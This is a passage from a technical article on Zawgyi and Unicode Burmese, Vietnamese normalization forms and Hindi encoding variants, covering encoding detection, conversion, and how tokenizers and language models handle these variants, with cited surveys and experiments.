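Transitions that are more common in Zawgyi lower the score *S*, and those more common in Unicode raise it. One transition that is 20 times as common in Zawgyi contributes about −3, which alone gives a Zawgyi probability of just over 95%. The Zawgyi version of *Myanmar* starts with a transition that strongly suggests Zawgyi, because U+103B is a common first character in Zawgyi, but in standard Unicode it is a medial, which never starts a word. Of two example strings on the slides, one scores −24.0, for a Zawgyi probability of 1.0000 to four decimal places, and the other scores +10.7, for a probability of 0.0000.

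Users of the library must choose the probability above which text counts as Zawgyi. Google suggests 0.05 when missing Zawgyi is the worse mistake, for instance when a person will check the result, and says the detector then misses fewer than 1% of Zawgyi strings. For automatic conversion, Google suggests 0.95, at which the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of Unicode strings.

These thresholds are only a starting point, because the formula assumes the two encodings are equally common. A string with a score of zero gets a 50% probability of being Zawgyi. If Zawgyi messages outnumber Unicode ones by 87 to 1, the same string is about 99% likely to be Zawgyi. Google therefore recommends that users test the detector on labelled samples of their own data and set a higher threshold where most of the text is Unicode.

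### Where detection fails

Short strings give the detector few transitions to analyze, but some are still easy to classify. The documentation for the Python version, Google's *Tools for processing font encodings used in Myanmar*, has an example with only three code points and a Zawgyi probability of 0.999772. The string contains U+1039 followed by a tone mark, which is normal in Zawgyi but invalid in Unicode, where a consonant has to come next. A short string without such a clue tends to score closer to 0.5. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, a 2019 account of its own detector, names short messages and comments as a cause of lower accuracy.

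Some strings are identical in both encodings, usually because they consist mostly of plain consonants. The detector may return any value for these, but a wrong result is harmless if conversion leaves the string unchanged. Google suggests running the converter and comparing its output with the original.

Mixed text is harder to handle. News pages and other publishers in Myanmar often put a Zawgyi and a Unicode version of the same message into one post so that everyone could read it. The detector adds up the transitions across the whole post to produce a single score. Joining the two example strings from the slides would give a total of about −13.3, which corresponds to a probability of almost 1 that the combined text is Zawgyi. Converting it would then garble the Unicode half. Scoring each paragraph separately would avoid this, unless the writer switched encodings within a paragraph.

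Text in other languages causes less trouble because the detector ignores everything except spaces and Myanmar-range characters other than digits. A long English comment with one Burmese word therefore counts as a very short string.

For Shan, Mon and Karen, the main danger is that the detector misclassifies correct Unicode as Zawgyi. Google's training data includes Unicode text in all three languages, as well as in Pali, so that the model can learn their normal transitions. This seems to have worked at least for Mon, since Carr and colleagues show Mon search results before and after the new detector as an example of the improvement. But the only Zawgyi text in the training data is Burmese. The detector also gives only the probability that a string is Zawgyi rather than Unicode, so it cannot report that text is in neither encoding, as with text from a Zawgyi-style Shan keyboard or in an older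 Burmese font such as Myazedi.

The kind of writing a model is trained on matters too. Google trained its model on several megabytes of text from websites. Facebook retrained the same kind of model on public posts because they are shorter and contain slang, abbreviations and typing errors. Facebook gives no accuracy figures for either version, so it is hard to say how much the retraining helped.

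An app can sometimes use the phone's font as another clue. Some pairs of code points merge into one character in a Zawgyi font but stay side by side in a Unicode font, or the reverse. Facebook's app draws such a string out of sight and measures its width to find out which font the phone has. This shows how the phone displays text, and probably how its owner types, but not the encoding of text copied from elsewhere.

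### Converting Zawgyi by rule

Once a program knows that a text is Zawgyi, the rest is fairly mechanical. The converter replaces each Zawgyi code point with the Unicode code point or sequence that has the same meaning, and then puts the signs into Unicode's order. For the name of Myanmar, it has to make these changes:

1. Replace U+103B with U+103C, both copies of U+1039 with U+103A, and U+108F with U+1014. The string now has the right code points, but the *r* sign is still in front of the *m*.
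2. Move the *r* sign to the other side of the *m*. The string now matches the Unicode version exactly.

The replacements need care because several code points have meanings in both systems. Zawgyi's *r* sign becomes U+103C, which is the code point for *w* in Zawgyi. A program that replaced all the *r* signs and then all the *w* signs would turn every *r* into a *w*. A correct converter also removes many duplicate spellings, including those of *myo*, because it maps all eight *r* shapes to one code point.

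Google's rules are the same as those in the Common Locale Data Repository, a shared collection of language data that many programs use. ICU, a standard software library for handling Unicode text, has included them since version 58, so developers can use them in most programming languages without writing their own. The database program Presto has a function, described in its *Internationalization Functions*, that converts Zawgyi to Unicode and leaves Unicode text unchanged. A second function labels text as either Zawgyi or Unicode, with no option for uncertain cases.

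Most of the damage comes from converting text that was already Unicode. If a program treats the Unicode version of *Myanmar* as Zawgyi, it changes the *r* sign to a *w* and each asat to a *y*. The same mistake adds a small *g* to a Karen word with the vowel U+1062. The converted text is wrong for both people and software, and a later check may not reveal what happened. Safe conversion therefore depends on first detecting the encoding correctly.

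### Searching Google in Zawgyi

In mid-2017, Google search worked poorly for Zawgyi users in Myanmar. A search for the country's name in Unicode found 3 million results, with Wikipedia first. The same search in Zawgyi found 100,000, with less reputable pages and less relevant pictures. Google's index was in Unicode, so Zawgyi queries mostly failed to match it. The results page was also in Unicode, so its text was unreadable on a Zawgyi phone.

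Yet the detector classed 78.7% of search queries as strongly Zawgyi and only 0.9% as strongly Unicode. It was uncertain about the other 20.5% because queries are short. One would expect a much smaller uncertain share for whole web pages.

The converter left most of the uncertain queries unchanged, so their encoding didn't matter. For 3% of queries, the encoding was unclear and made a difference, and Google could search for both versions of those. Google also used the new detector and converter on the pages in its index, and sent a Unicode font with the results page so that Zawgyi phones could display it.

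The 3% figure depends on what people typed into a search box in 2017. It may not hold for chatbot prompts or social media posts, which are longer on average but more likely to mix encodings or languages.

### The national switch and what remains

The government set 1 October 2019 as the date for Myanmar to move to Unicode. Its ministries had finished moving that April. The Myanmar Computer Federation, an industry body, concentrated on five groups, including phone companies, device makers and publishers, because it believed ordinary users would follow. The Ministry of Information told news organisations to use Unicode on their websites and social media pages from 1 October, although its email to Frontier Myanmar about the change was in Zawgyi.

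About 90% of people with a device were still using Zawgyi in the weeks before the switch. An IT specialist at Phandeeyar, a technology centre in Yangon, expected many of them to change within three months but thought some would not. Ye Myat Thu doubted most Zawgyi users could manage the move and expected people to stay with content they could read. To ease the change, Facebook automatically converted posts to the encoding each reader's phone used. It promised to continue until most people in the country used Unicode.

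Facebook's conversion from Zawgyi to Unicode also caused problems for Karen speakers. On 21 February 2025, International Mother Language Day, a Karen literature and technology group began a month-long campaign asking Facebook to switch off the conversion so that people could write and read Karen correctly, according to the Karen news service KIC News (2025). Facebook's detector was presumably mistaking Karen text for Zawgyi, an error Google had tried to prevent years earlier by training on Karen.

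In late July, Saw Aung Myin (2025), who ran a petition on the subject, reported that Facebook and Messenger had stopped converting between the two encodings, as the campaign had wanted. The change followed an announcement in June. A year later, KIC News (2026) opened an interview with him by asking about the use of Karen Unicode on Facebook.

Once Zawgyi becomes rare, there is good reason to stop automatic conversion, because it can damage nearly as many posts as it repairs. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of Unicode posts, the upper limit Google gives for its stricter threshold. If 9,000 of 10,000 posts are in Zawgyi, conversion damages 10 posts and repairs nearly 9,000. If only 100 are in Zawgyi, it damages 99 and repairs about 100. The damage can be worse for posts in minority languages, because detectors tend to make more mistakes with them.

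Facebook's decision is also the best recent sign of how far Zawgyi has declined. If the company kept its 2019 promise, most people in Myanmar were using Unicode by mid-2025. This evidence is indirect and doesn't give a percentage. Recent counts of Zawgyi phones or posts, comparable to the figures from 2017 to 2019, are hard to find.

Changing the font on a phone does not convert what its owner wrote years ago, so old text can remain in Zawgyi. Ye Myat Thu asked in 2019 what companies like Facebook and Google would do with their old Zawgyi data, and there is no public answer that covers the web as a whole. *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025), a paper on testing language models in Burmese, says that some Burmese text online is still not in Unicode and can end up in collections of raw web data. One such collection, *MADLAD-400* (2023), contained enough Zawgyi that its developers ran a detector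 over it and converted every document with a Zawgyi probability above 50%.

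## What the variants do to tokenization

A language model usually receives different tokens for two encodings of the same word. In Vietnamese, the decomposed form of a word has more bytes than the composed form, and many tokenizers split it in places where they keep the composed form whole. A Zawgyi word can have as many bytes as its standard Unicode equivalent and still produce different tokens. About half of the most downloaded open models apply NFC before tokenizing, which removes the Vietnamese difference but not the Zawgyi one.

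### One word, step by step

In *From Bytes to Subwords*, van der Goot (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Of these, all the models with a size such as "7B" in their names, which usually indicates a recent text-generating model, use byte pair encoding (BPE). This method builds a vocabulary by joining units that often occur side by side. The steps below show how the BPE tokenizer of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, processes the word *Việt* in NFC and in NFD.

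1. **Normalizer.** GPT-2 has none, so both forms continue unchanged.

2. **Splitting rule.** The tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, and no token can extend from one piece into the next. The rule depends on Unicode's categories, which sort code points into letters, marks, numbers, punctuation and so on. GPT-2's rule makes one piece of each unbroken run of letters, and another of each run of characters that are not letters, numbers or spaces. Composed *Việt* is four letters and stays whole. In the decomposed form, the dot and the circumflex are marks, so the first piece ends after *Vie*. The two marks make a piece of their own, and the *t* makes another.

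3. **Bytes.** The tokenizer converts each piece to UTF-8. The composed word becomes six bytes, 56 69 E1 BB 87 74. The decomposed word becomes eight, 56 69 65 CC A3 CC 82 74.

4. **Merges.** Within each piece, the tokenizer joins neighbouring bytes according to a list of merges from its training, in the order in which it learned them. Whatever remains when no merge applies is a token.

The composed word can therefore become one to six tokens, depending on the merges. The decomposed word can become three to eight. No amount of decomposed Vietnamese in the training text could bring it below three, because merges can't cross the cuts.

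Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, compare this rule with the one for GPT-4. The GPT-4 rule allows a single character other than a letter, digit or line ending at the front of a run of letters. A combining mark qualifies, so a lone mark can end up attached to the letters after it, although it belongs to the letter before it. This happens with the half-composed form from the Windows keyboard:

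| Form of *Việt* | Bytes | Pieces under GPT-2's rule | Pieces under GPT-4's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | 6 | *Việt* | *Việt* |
| Half-composed | 7 | *Viê*, dot, *t* | *Viê*, dot with *t* |
| NFD | 8 | *Vie*, dot with circumflex, *t* | *Vie*, dot with circumflex, *t* |

Schmidt and colleagues call the separation of letters from their marks a flaw. They propose a rule that keeps each letter with the marks that follow it, so that all three forms of *Việt* stay in one piece. Unlike normalization, this rule doesn't alter the text, and the original code points can always be recovered from the tokens. But the three forms still have different bytes, so without a normalizer they still become different tokens.

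### Why the rarer form takes more tokens

BPE training starts from single bytes and counts which pair of neighbours occurs most often in the whole training text. One such pair could be a space followed by *t*, as in *Tip of the hat*, the example phrase used by Schmidt and colleagues. The program adds the most frequent pair to the list of merges and replaces it everywhere with a new token. It then repeats the count and merge until the vocabulary is full.

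If most of the Vietnamese in the training text is composed, the tokenizer probably merges the bytes E1 BB early, because many Vietnamese letters start with them, including *ệ* (E1 BB 87), *ề*, *ộ* and *ữ*. Later merges can build *ệ* and then whole syllables. The dot below (CC A3) appears as a separate mark only in text that is not fully composed. If such text is rare, the tokenizer may never merge CC A3, and the dot remains two tokens wherever it occurs.

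The extra tokens come from the rarity of the decomposed form as well as its longer encoding. A tokenizer trained mainly on decomposed Vietnamese might have no merges for the bytes of *ệ*, and it would then split the composed form into more tokens instead. ByT5, a Google model, reads bytes directly and has no merges, so rarity doesn't affect its token count. Apart from special markers, *Việt* is always six tokens in NFC and eight in NFD.

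For common words in a well-covered language, the splitting rule largely determines the tokens. Schmidt and colleagues trained tokenizers on part of the MiniPile text collection and tested them on the rest. With BPE, well over 90% of the pieces the rule produced became single tokens. An English word therefore usually takes one token, whereas decomposed *Việt* takes three or more under the same rule.

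### Hindi and Burmese under a letters-only rule

NFC can prevent these cuts in Vietnamese but not in Hindi. Unicode classifies Devanagari vowel signs, the virama and the nukta dot as marks, and most combinations of a consonant and a vowel sign have no single code point. GPT-2's rule therefore cuts हिन्दी ("Hindi") into six pieces, one for each code point. GPT-4's rule cuts it into four, but it groups the first vowel sign with the *n* after it instead of the *h* before it, and the virama with the *d* instead of the *n*. Schmidt and colleagues cite work by Velayuthan and Sarveswaran (2025) that found similar breaks in Tamil and Sinhala.

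NFC makes GPT-2's pre-tokenization rule split some Hindi words into more pieces. The treebank's word for "flood", बाढ़, is nine bytes and three pieces when its last letter is a single code point. NFC turns that letter into two code points, so the word becomes twelve bytes and four pieces.

Burmese vowel signs, medials and the asat are marks too. Applying each rule to the two encodings of *Myanmar naing-ngan* from the previous section gives these numbers of pieces:

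| Splitting rule | Standard Unicode | Zawgyi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 6 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 1 | 2 |

The older rules split Zawgyi into fewer pieces partly because it puts the *r* sign before the *m*, which leaves the *m* and the *n* in one run of letters. Its special short-legged *n* also counts as a mark, so it joins the vowel signs around it. The newer rule keeps the standard version whole but cuts Zawgyi after its first code point, the *r* sign, because that sign is a mark with no letter before it.

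These numbers set a minimum for the token count and don't show which version takes more tokens in practice. That depends on the merges.

### Same byte count, different merges

Both versions of the country's name are 39 bytes long, and they have the same byte in 33 positions. Nearly all the code points start with the bytes E1 80, so two Burmese signs often differ only in their last byte.

A one-byte difference can keep a tokenizer from merging a sequence into a single token. The syllable *myan* ends in an *n* with an asat, which is encoded as E1 80 94 E1 80 BA in standard Unicode and E1 80 94 E1 80 B9 in Zawgyi. In standard Burmese text, the first sequence is very common because so many syllables end this way. The second is much less common because it occurs only where another consonant sits beneath an *n*. A tokenizer that keeps marks with their letters, and whose Burmese training text is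 mostly standard, may therefore have a single token for the standard syllable ending but need several for the Zawgyi one.

A tokenizer trained on unconverted web pages from the years when Zawgyi was dominant might instead have better merges for Zawgyi than for Burmese in standard Unicode. Published token counts for the same text in both encodings are hard to find.

A monitoring tool that looks for unusually long token sequences might also miss Zawgyi text. When a Vietnamese letter breaks into unfamiliar bytes, the number of tokens usually goes up, but Zawgyi text can instead produce ordinary Burmese tokens in the wrong places. For example, Zawgyi uses U+103B for its *r* sign, but in standard text that code point is a common *y* sign and may well have its own token.

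### Normalizers in popular models

Van der Goot collected the 500 models on 27 November 2025 and looked for Unicode normalization in two ways. He read each tokenizer's normalizer setting, and he converted test characters to tokens and back to text to see whether the result matched a standard form. He counted a match only if every test character agreed. Combining the two methods, he found NFC in 242 models and other forms in 9.

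He could not identify a form for the remaining 249 models. Some of them probably pass text through unchanged, while others remove accents, which his test does not count as a Unicode form. Gorman and Pinter describe the usual method, which is to convert the text to NFD and delete the marks that take up no space of their own. Both encodings of *Việt* then become *Viet*, but the Vietnamese words *ma* ("ghost"), *má* ("mother") and *mà* ("but") also become identical. In Hindi, the same method deletes several vowel signs because Unicode puts them in the same category as accents.

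The share using NFC is higher than in the smaller comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, where only Qwen 3 and Aya used it, while TokenMonster used NFD and XGLM used NFKC. But that comparison included each tokenizer once, whereas van der Goot counted models, and his 500 models had only 255 distinct tokenizers. He also cautions that tutorials and default settings inflate some download counts, so his survey is a rough guide to what people use.

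Developers also copy splitting rules. Of the roughly 180 byte-level BPE tokenizers in the survey, 91 use a rule equivalent to GPT-2's, and similar letters-only rules bring the total to 162. Only four have a rule that visibly allows marks inside a word. Most of the rules still contain a list of English contractions, which splits *e'mail* into *e*, *'m* and *ail*. Van der Goot takes this as a sign that developers reuse the rule without much thought. Because of this reuse, the same bad splits in Hindi and Burmese recur in models from different companies.

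The 242 models that apply NFC convert the two encodings of *Việt* to the same string. The two encodings of *Myanmar* remain different strings because none of the four Unicode normalization forms converts Zawgyi to standard Unicode.

The survey covers only models whose tokenizers are public. Somide (2026) points out in *The African Language Tax* that Anthropic and Google offer services that count tokens for Claude and Gemini but don't reveal the vocabulary or how they split the text. An outsider could still test whether a service normalizes text before counting by submitting the same Vietnamese paragraph in NFC and NFD. Different counts would show that it doesn't, but equal counts wouldn't prove that it does.

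### Measured differences in token counts

Token counts that compare NFC with NFD on the same Vietnamese, Indic or African text are hard to find. Several published experiments make similar comparisons, but each measures something slightly different.

Gorman and Pinter counted tokens for one sentence each in Spanish, Arabic and Hebrew, with and without accents and other marks:

| Tokenizer | Spanish, with and without marks | Arabic, with and without marks | Hebrew, with and without marks |
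|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 63, 62 | 62, 28 | 98, 42 |
| Multilingual BERT | 61, 60 | 47, 12 | 58, 20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 57, 56 | 77, 26 | 42, 17 |

Spanish accented letters normally have single code points, and the marks add almost no tokens. Arabic and Hebrew vowel marks are separate code points that most writers leave out, so they are rare in training text. Adding them makes the sentences take two to four times as many tokens, and the tokenizers often split a letter from its mark. Decomposed Vietnamese also has separate marks that may be rare in training text, so its token count will probably rise too. The increase could be quite different in size, though, and one sentence per language is a very small sample. The Arabic figure of 12 is also too low, because multilingual BERT replaced three of the words with its token for unknown text.

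*Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* reports a much larger experiment, with tokenizers trained on raw and normalized text in 17 languages and 11 scripts. The researchers measured fertility, the average number of tokens per space-separated word, on 997 test sentences. They compared BPE with Unigram, an algorithm that starts with a large set of possible tokens and removes the least useful ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, normalization lowered average fertility from 1.695 to 1.663 for Unigram and from 1.717 to 1.664 for BPE. For Unigram, that saves about 32 tokens per 1,000 words.

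The main step of the normalization in this experiment replaces the dot for a nasal sound with the matching nasal consonant, so हिंदी becomes हिन्दी. The change affected 4.36% of the words in the test data, from none in Tamil to 21% in Telugu. This normalization is different from NFC and NFD.

Even this modest saving is doubtful, because the published tables give different figures for Sindhi. One gives 2.024 tokens per word for normalized Sindhi with Unigram, and another gives 1.385 for what should be the same tokenizer. The reported average of 1.663 depends on the lower figure. With the higher figure, the average would be about 1.70, slightly worse than without normalization. Most of the saving for BPE would disappear in the same way. Unigram fertility did fall in 15 of the 17 languages, but usually by less than 1%.

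The experiment also used a separate tokenizer for each version of the text. An existing chatbot's vocabulary is already fixed, so the effect could be larger when someone types an unusual variant into it.

Somide's study of 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers shows how high token counts can get when a vocabulary lacks the right merges. N'Ko, a West African script, takes about 10.9 tokens per word with nearly every tokenizer, compared with about 1.2 for English. The only clear exception is Qwen 3, at 7.5, whose vocabulary seems to include some N'Ko. Amharic takes 9.0 tokens per word with the tokenizer Somide lists for GPT-5 but 3.0 with Gemma 4's. These differences are between languages and scripts, so they suggest an extreme case rather than the typical increase for a variant. Since AI companies charge by the token, someone whose keyboard produces a poorly covered variant could pay more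 for the same message.

Somide converted all text to NFC before counting. In the methods section, Somide also describes a comparison of NFC and NFD for the Ethiopic script and for African languages in Arabic script, and warns that inconsistent forms could double the token count, but the study doesn't report results for this comparison. It would have shown little for Ethiopic, because Ethiopic characters don't decompose. The collections Somide used had no Hausa text in Arabic script.

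Yoruba would have been a better test. It often puts a tone mark above a vowel that already has a dot below, as in *ẹ́*. Unicode has no single code point for this combination, so NFC leaves the tone mark separate and a letters-only rule splits it from the vowel. Yoruba takes 2.3 tokens per word with the GPT-5 tokenizer and 3.1 with OpenAI's older one, while Hausa written in the Latin alphabet takes 1.6 and 2.1. Yoruba's marks may explain part of that gap, but the languages differ in too many other ways to say how much.

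### When the serving software differs

A model's developers usually train it with one program, and other people may run it with another. Each program needs its own implementation of the normalizer, the splitting rule and the merges. If one of these is missing or slightly wrong, the model still runs, but some text produces different tokens from those in training.

Developers of this software know that exact agreement is difficult. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, the BPE part of the tokenizer simplifies the handling of Unicode and "most likely does not work 100% correctly", according to a comment in its tokenizer file, *llama-vocab.cpp*. The project's script *test tokenizer random* feeds random text to its own tokenizer and Hugging Face's to check whether they agree. Its change log mentions a failing case for the Falcon model. *unicode : add custom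 Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault on long input* (nhs000, 2026) adds separate code for a single model family's splitting rule because long input was crashing the program.

Normalization can also differ between programs. OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, includes its own prepared tables of Unicode normalization data. Its developers have to regenerate them to pick up changes from SentencePiece, the tokenizer library it follows, so the two could normalize text differently between updates. Cuenca (2026), in *Swift Transformers matches Hugging Face tokenizers byte-for-byte*, announced that version 1.3.3 of swift-transformers, a Hugging Face library for Apple devices, matches the original tokenizers exactly on difficult text, including combined Korean letters and Japanese voicing marks. Earlier versions presumably did not always match. Korean and Japanese, like Vietnamese, have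 composed and decomposed forms.

These cases make it plausible that a program could skip NFC altogether, though none of them shows this happening. The mistake would be easy to overlook because English text would produce the same tokens with or without NFC.

Skipping the NFC step could do more harm to a model trained with NFC than to one trained on raw text. Qwen 3's tokenizer applies NFC, which always splits the single code point for the Hindi letter ड़ (U+095C). If Qwen 3's developers used that tokenizer throughout training, the model never received that code point. A program without the NFC step would pass the code point on to the merges, producing a token sequence for the letter that was not in the model's training data. Raw web training text would probably have included both forms at least occasionally. Van der Goot suggests normalizing only part of the training text so that a model learns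 to handle both.

Anyone running a model can check for this fault by entering *Việt* in NFC and NFD and comparing the token IDs. If the two forms get identical IDs from the original tokenizer but different IDs from the serving program, the program has lost the normalizer.

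## Whether language models treat the variants alike

A model whose tokenizer applies NFC treats composed and decomposed Vietnamese alike because it receives the same tokens for both. When the tokens differ, as they do for Zawgyi and standard Unicode Burmese, how well the model reads each variant depends on its training text. Most experiments on similar changes to text found that models read the changed text less well but could still read it. Published tests of current models on Zawgyi or NFD text are hard to find.

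### Zawgyi in the training data

CC-100 is a collection of text in more than 100 languages. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh built it from web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive, saved in 2018, to recreate the training data of Facebook's multilingual model XLM-R. Hugging Face's page for the collection lists 46 megabytes of Burmese in standard Unicode and 178 megabytes in Zawgyi, so about four-fifths of the Burmese is in Zawgyi. These are probably compressed sizes, since the page lists Amharic at 133 megabytes but also gives its full size as 935 million bytes. The collection has little Burmese in either encoding compared with its 28 gigabytes of Vietnamese and 82 gigabytes of English.

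For a model trained on Burmese text in both encodings, without conversion, the two are almost like separate languages that share an alphabet. The model can learn each from its own pages, and some text helps connect them. Names in Latin letters and web addresses are the same in both, and the publishers who posted every message twice, once in each encoding, in effect supplied translations. But the model also has to use the surrounding text to determine whether U+103B is a *y* or an *r*, and it has fewer examples of each encoding than it would if all the text used one. In CC-100, the standard encoding has the smaller share of Burmese text, although most people in Myanmar have probably switched to it since.

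Developers can avoid this by converting the Zawgyi first. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a translation system whose Burmese text came partly from five Common Crawl snapshots. The text was in both encodings, so the team ran Google's detector and converted all the Zawgyi it found. Removing duplicates left about 28 million lines. The system came first in the competition in both translation directions, but the team did not train a version on unconverted text, so it isn't clear how much the conversion helped.

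Converting the Zawgyi in CC-100 would give a model nearly five times as much standard Burmese to train on. But the only Zawgyi left in the training data would be what the detector missed, so the model might not interpret Zawgyi input correctly. The same applies to models trained on MADLAD-400, whose developers did convert its Zawgyi. Such models need a converter for their input as long as anyone still sends them Zawgyi.

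A third possibility is that developers discard Zawgyi text, which could happen by accident. Some programs for cleaning web text, including the one behind CC-100, can select pages that resemble Wikipedia. Burmese Wikipedia uses Unicode, so such a filter would probably rate Zawgyi pages as low quality unless someone handled them separately.

Developers face a similar choice with composed and decomposed letters. A model trained only on NFC text depends on its normalizer, while one trained on raw text has probably processed both forms in training. It is often hard to find out which option developers chose. According to Gorman and Pinter, even a model's detailed documentation may not describe how its developers prepared the text.

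### A Hindi parser with and without normalization

Gorman and Pinter ran the most direct experiment on encoding variants, using the Hindi Dependency Treebank, which contains dotted letters in both encodings. They rebuilt a parser from the 2017 competition with its published settings, then trained and tested it on the unmodified treebank. Its labeled attachment score (the percentage of words for which it correctly found both the word they depend on and the type of grammatical link) was 87.09. When they applied NFKC to the training and test text and changed nothing else, the score rose to 87.38.

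The gain is about three more correct words in every thousand, or 2.25% fewer errors. A difference this small could be partly chance, since a parser trained twice from different random starting values seldom gets the same score. But the effect is probably larger on words with dotted letters, because most Hindi words have none. If the mixed encodings affected one word in fifty, for example, the gain would be about 15 more correct words per hundred affected.

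The experiment compared mixed text with uniform text. It did not train a parser on one form and test it on the other, which would be closer to the situation of someone whose keyboard produces a form that is rare in the training data, and the penalty there could well be larger. However, a modern language model is trained on far more Hindi than one treebank contains, probably including many examples of both forms of any common word, which should make the penalty smaller. The parsing result doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

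Gorman and Pinter also collected cases in which adding or removing a mark changed a model's output. Readers can see these differences, so they are not encoding variants, but the cases show how models can fail when a familiar word is written in an unfamiliar form. Russian writers may add an accent to show which syllable is stressed. MarianNMT, a translation system, mistranslated one Russian verb for "fall" as the Hebrew for "grow" only when it had the accent. With another verb for "fall", it made the mistake only when the accent was missing.

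A Romanian example suggests that a model can connect two spellings of a word and still do worse with one of them. Gorman and Pinter cite Buhnila (2025), who asked the medical model BioMistral to define terms written with and without diacritics. The model did better without them, which is how Romanians often type. Yet it tended to write the term with full diacritics in parentheses before defining it, so it had evidently connected the two spellings.

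### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each with the same architecture, starting values and mix of text, but gave each one the tokenizer of a different well-known model. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

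The main test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is or how many legs a cow has. Native speakers translated them and then altered them in ways that occur in real typing. With extra questions on arithmetic and science, the test has about 5,000 items. A model's score is the share of its correct answers that it loses after a change, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%.

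The table gives the losses for seven of the tokenizers and the average for all 14.

| Tokenizer | Normalizer | Farsi with vowel marks | Farsi from an Arabic keyboard | Farsi with invisible characters | English with look-alike letters | English in styled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | NFD | 21% | 25% | 18% | 9% | 60% |
| XGLM | NFKC | 44% | 41% | 19% | 3% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 | NFC | 41% | 47% | 38% | 11% | 63% |
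| Aya | NFC | 45% | 55% | 23% | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | none | 47% | 43% | 23% | 14% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 | none | 60% | 53% | 30% | 12% | 67% |
| ByT5 | none | 42% | 39% | 32% | 6% | 58% |
| Average of all 14 | | 41% | 43% | 24% | 11% | 59% |

Farsi writers normally leave out the marks for short vowels, though including them is also correct. Adding them lowered the models' average accuracy from about 78% to about 46%. Guessing would give 25%, so most of the models could still read some of the text. The model with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer fell to about 30%, close to the score for guessing.

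The Arabic keyboard is the closest the test comes to an encoding variant in a native script. Arabic and Farsi have separate code points for *k* and *y*. The two versions look the same in the middle of a word, and no Unicode normalization form merges them. But an Arabic keyboard lacks four Farsi letters, so some of the changes must have been visible, and the average loss of 43% can't be attributed to the invisible changes alone.

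Invisible characters caused a moderate loss in Farsi and none on average in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues think this is because Farsi legitimately uses such characters to control how letters join, so a misplaced one is more confusing. Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam also use them this way, so the effect there may be closer to that in Farsi.

Normalization helps most clearly with styled letters, such as the circled or double-width characters that people use for decoration. NFKC turns most of them back into ordinary letters before XGLM's tokenizer splits the text, and XGLM lost only 9%, while the other models lost 58% to 67%. NFKC keeps extra accents, however, and when the testers covered English words in them, XGLM lost 63% and the average model lost 60%.

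Qwen 3 and Aya gained no such advantage from NFC. They did no better than average on text with vowel marks or text typed on an Arabic keyboard, which is unsurprising because NFC doesn't remove the marks or merge the Arabic and Farsi letters.

TokenMonster's small losses are harder to explain, because it has only 32,000 tokens and its developer built the vocabulary from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that having fewer ways to split the same word helps. TokenMonster was less accurate on the unchanged questions, scoring 70% in Farsi against an average of 78%.

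Smaller gaps between tokenizers probably mean little. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different random starting values, and its loss on text with added marks, in Farsi and Chinese together, was 44%, 54% and 56%.

Making the model larger helped only slightly. Versions with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% across all the changes. Models that companies had trained on far more text did somewhat better, but unevenly. With added marks, Qwen 3's 14-billion-parameter model lost 23% and Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter model lost 47%. The largest model tested, Command R, had 35 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well lose less, but these figures don't show how much less.

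None of the changes tested was a switch between NFC and NFD or between Zawgyi and standard Unicode, so the test doesn't measure the effect of those switches. The results make it likely, however, that unfamiliar forms of a word reduce a model's accuracy.

### Why reading bytes doesn't solve the problem

ByT5 reads single bytes, so an unusual spelling can't break up a familiar token. But it has no built-in information about which byte sequences are equivalent. For example, the composed and decomposed forms of the Vietnamese letter ệ have no bytes in common, so the model has to learn from examples that they are equivalent, as other models do.

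Gorman and Pinter write that byte-level and character-level models are "not immune" to inconsistent encodings, though they may handle them better than models with larger tokens. The results for ByT5's tokenizer fit this. It lost only 4% on English spelling and grammar mistakes, the smallest loss among the 14 tokenizers, but was about average on Farsi vowel marks and worse than average on invisible characters. One likely reason is that a typing error changes only a byte or two in a word, while vowel marks add two bytes after many of the word's letters.

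The comparison put ByT5's tokenizer at somewhat of a disadvantage. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but a ByT5 token is only one byte, so the model with ByT5's tokenizer was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, while the one with XGLM's was trained on 477 gigabytes.

Some newer models read bytes but learn to combine them into larger units. One of these, the Byte Latent Transformer, lost 49% on text with added marks, compared with an average of 31% for the 20 existing models tested. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned grouping is itself a kind of tokenization and can have the same weaknesses. They also caution that the model was already weak in these languages, answering only 47% of the unchanged Farsi questions correctly.

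Another approach is to render the text as an image for the model to read. This would remove the difference between the two forms of é if the font drew them identically. It would not help with Zawgyi, because the program has to choose a font first. In a standard Burmese font, Zawgyi text would look as garbled to the model as it does to a person whose phone uses Unicode.

### Models that each learn a single encoding

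*When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, November 2026) suggests, from tests on other languages, that the choice of encoding may matter little for scripts like Burmese. This bears on whether Zawgyi is simply harder to learn than standard Burmese, in which case even a model trained on plenty of it would do badly. The researchers trained small models on Chinese, Korean, Tamil and Georgian, using 16 ways of turning text into units, including standard ones such as UTF-8, older national encodings and new inventions. Each model had about 120 million parameters and learned one language in one encoding. All the models for a language read the same text once, about six billion characters, and the researchers then measured how well they predicted new sentences.

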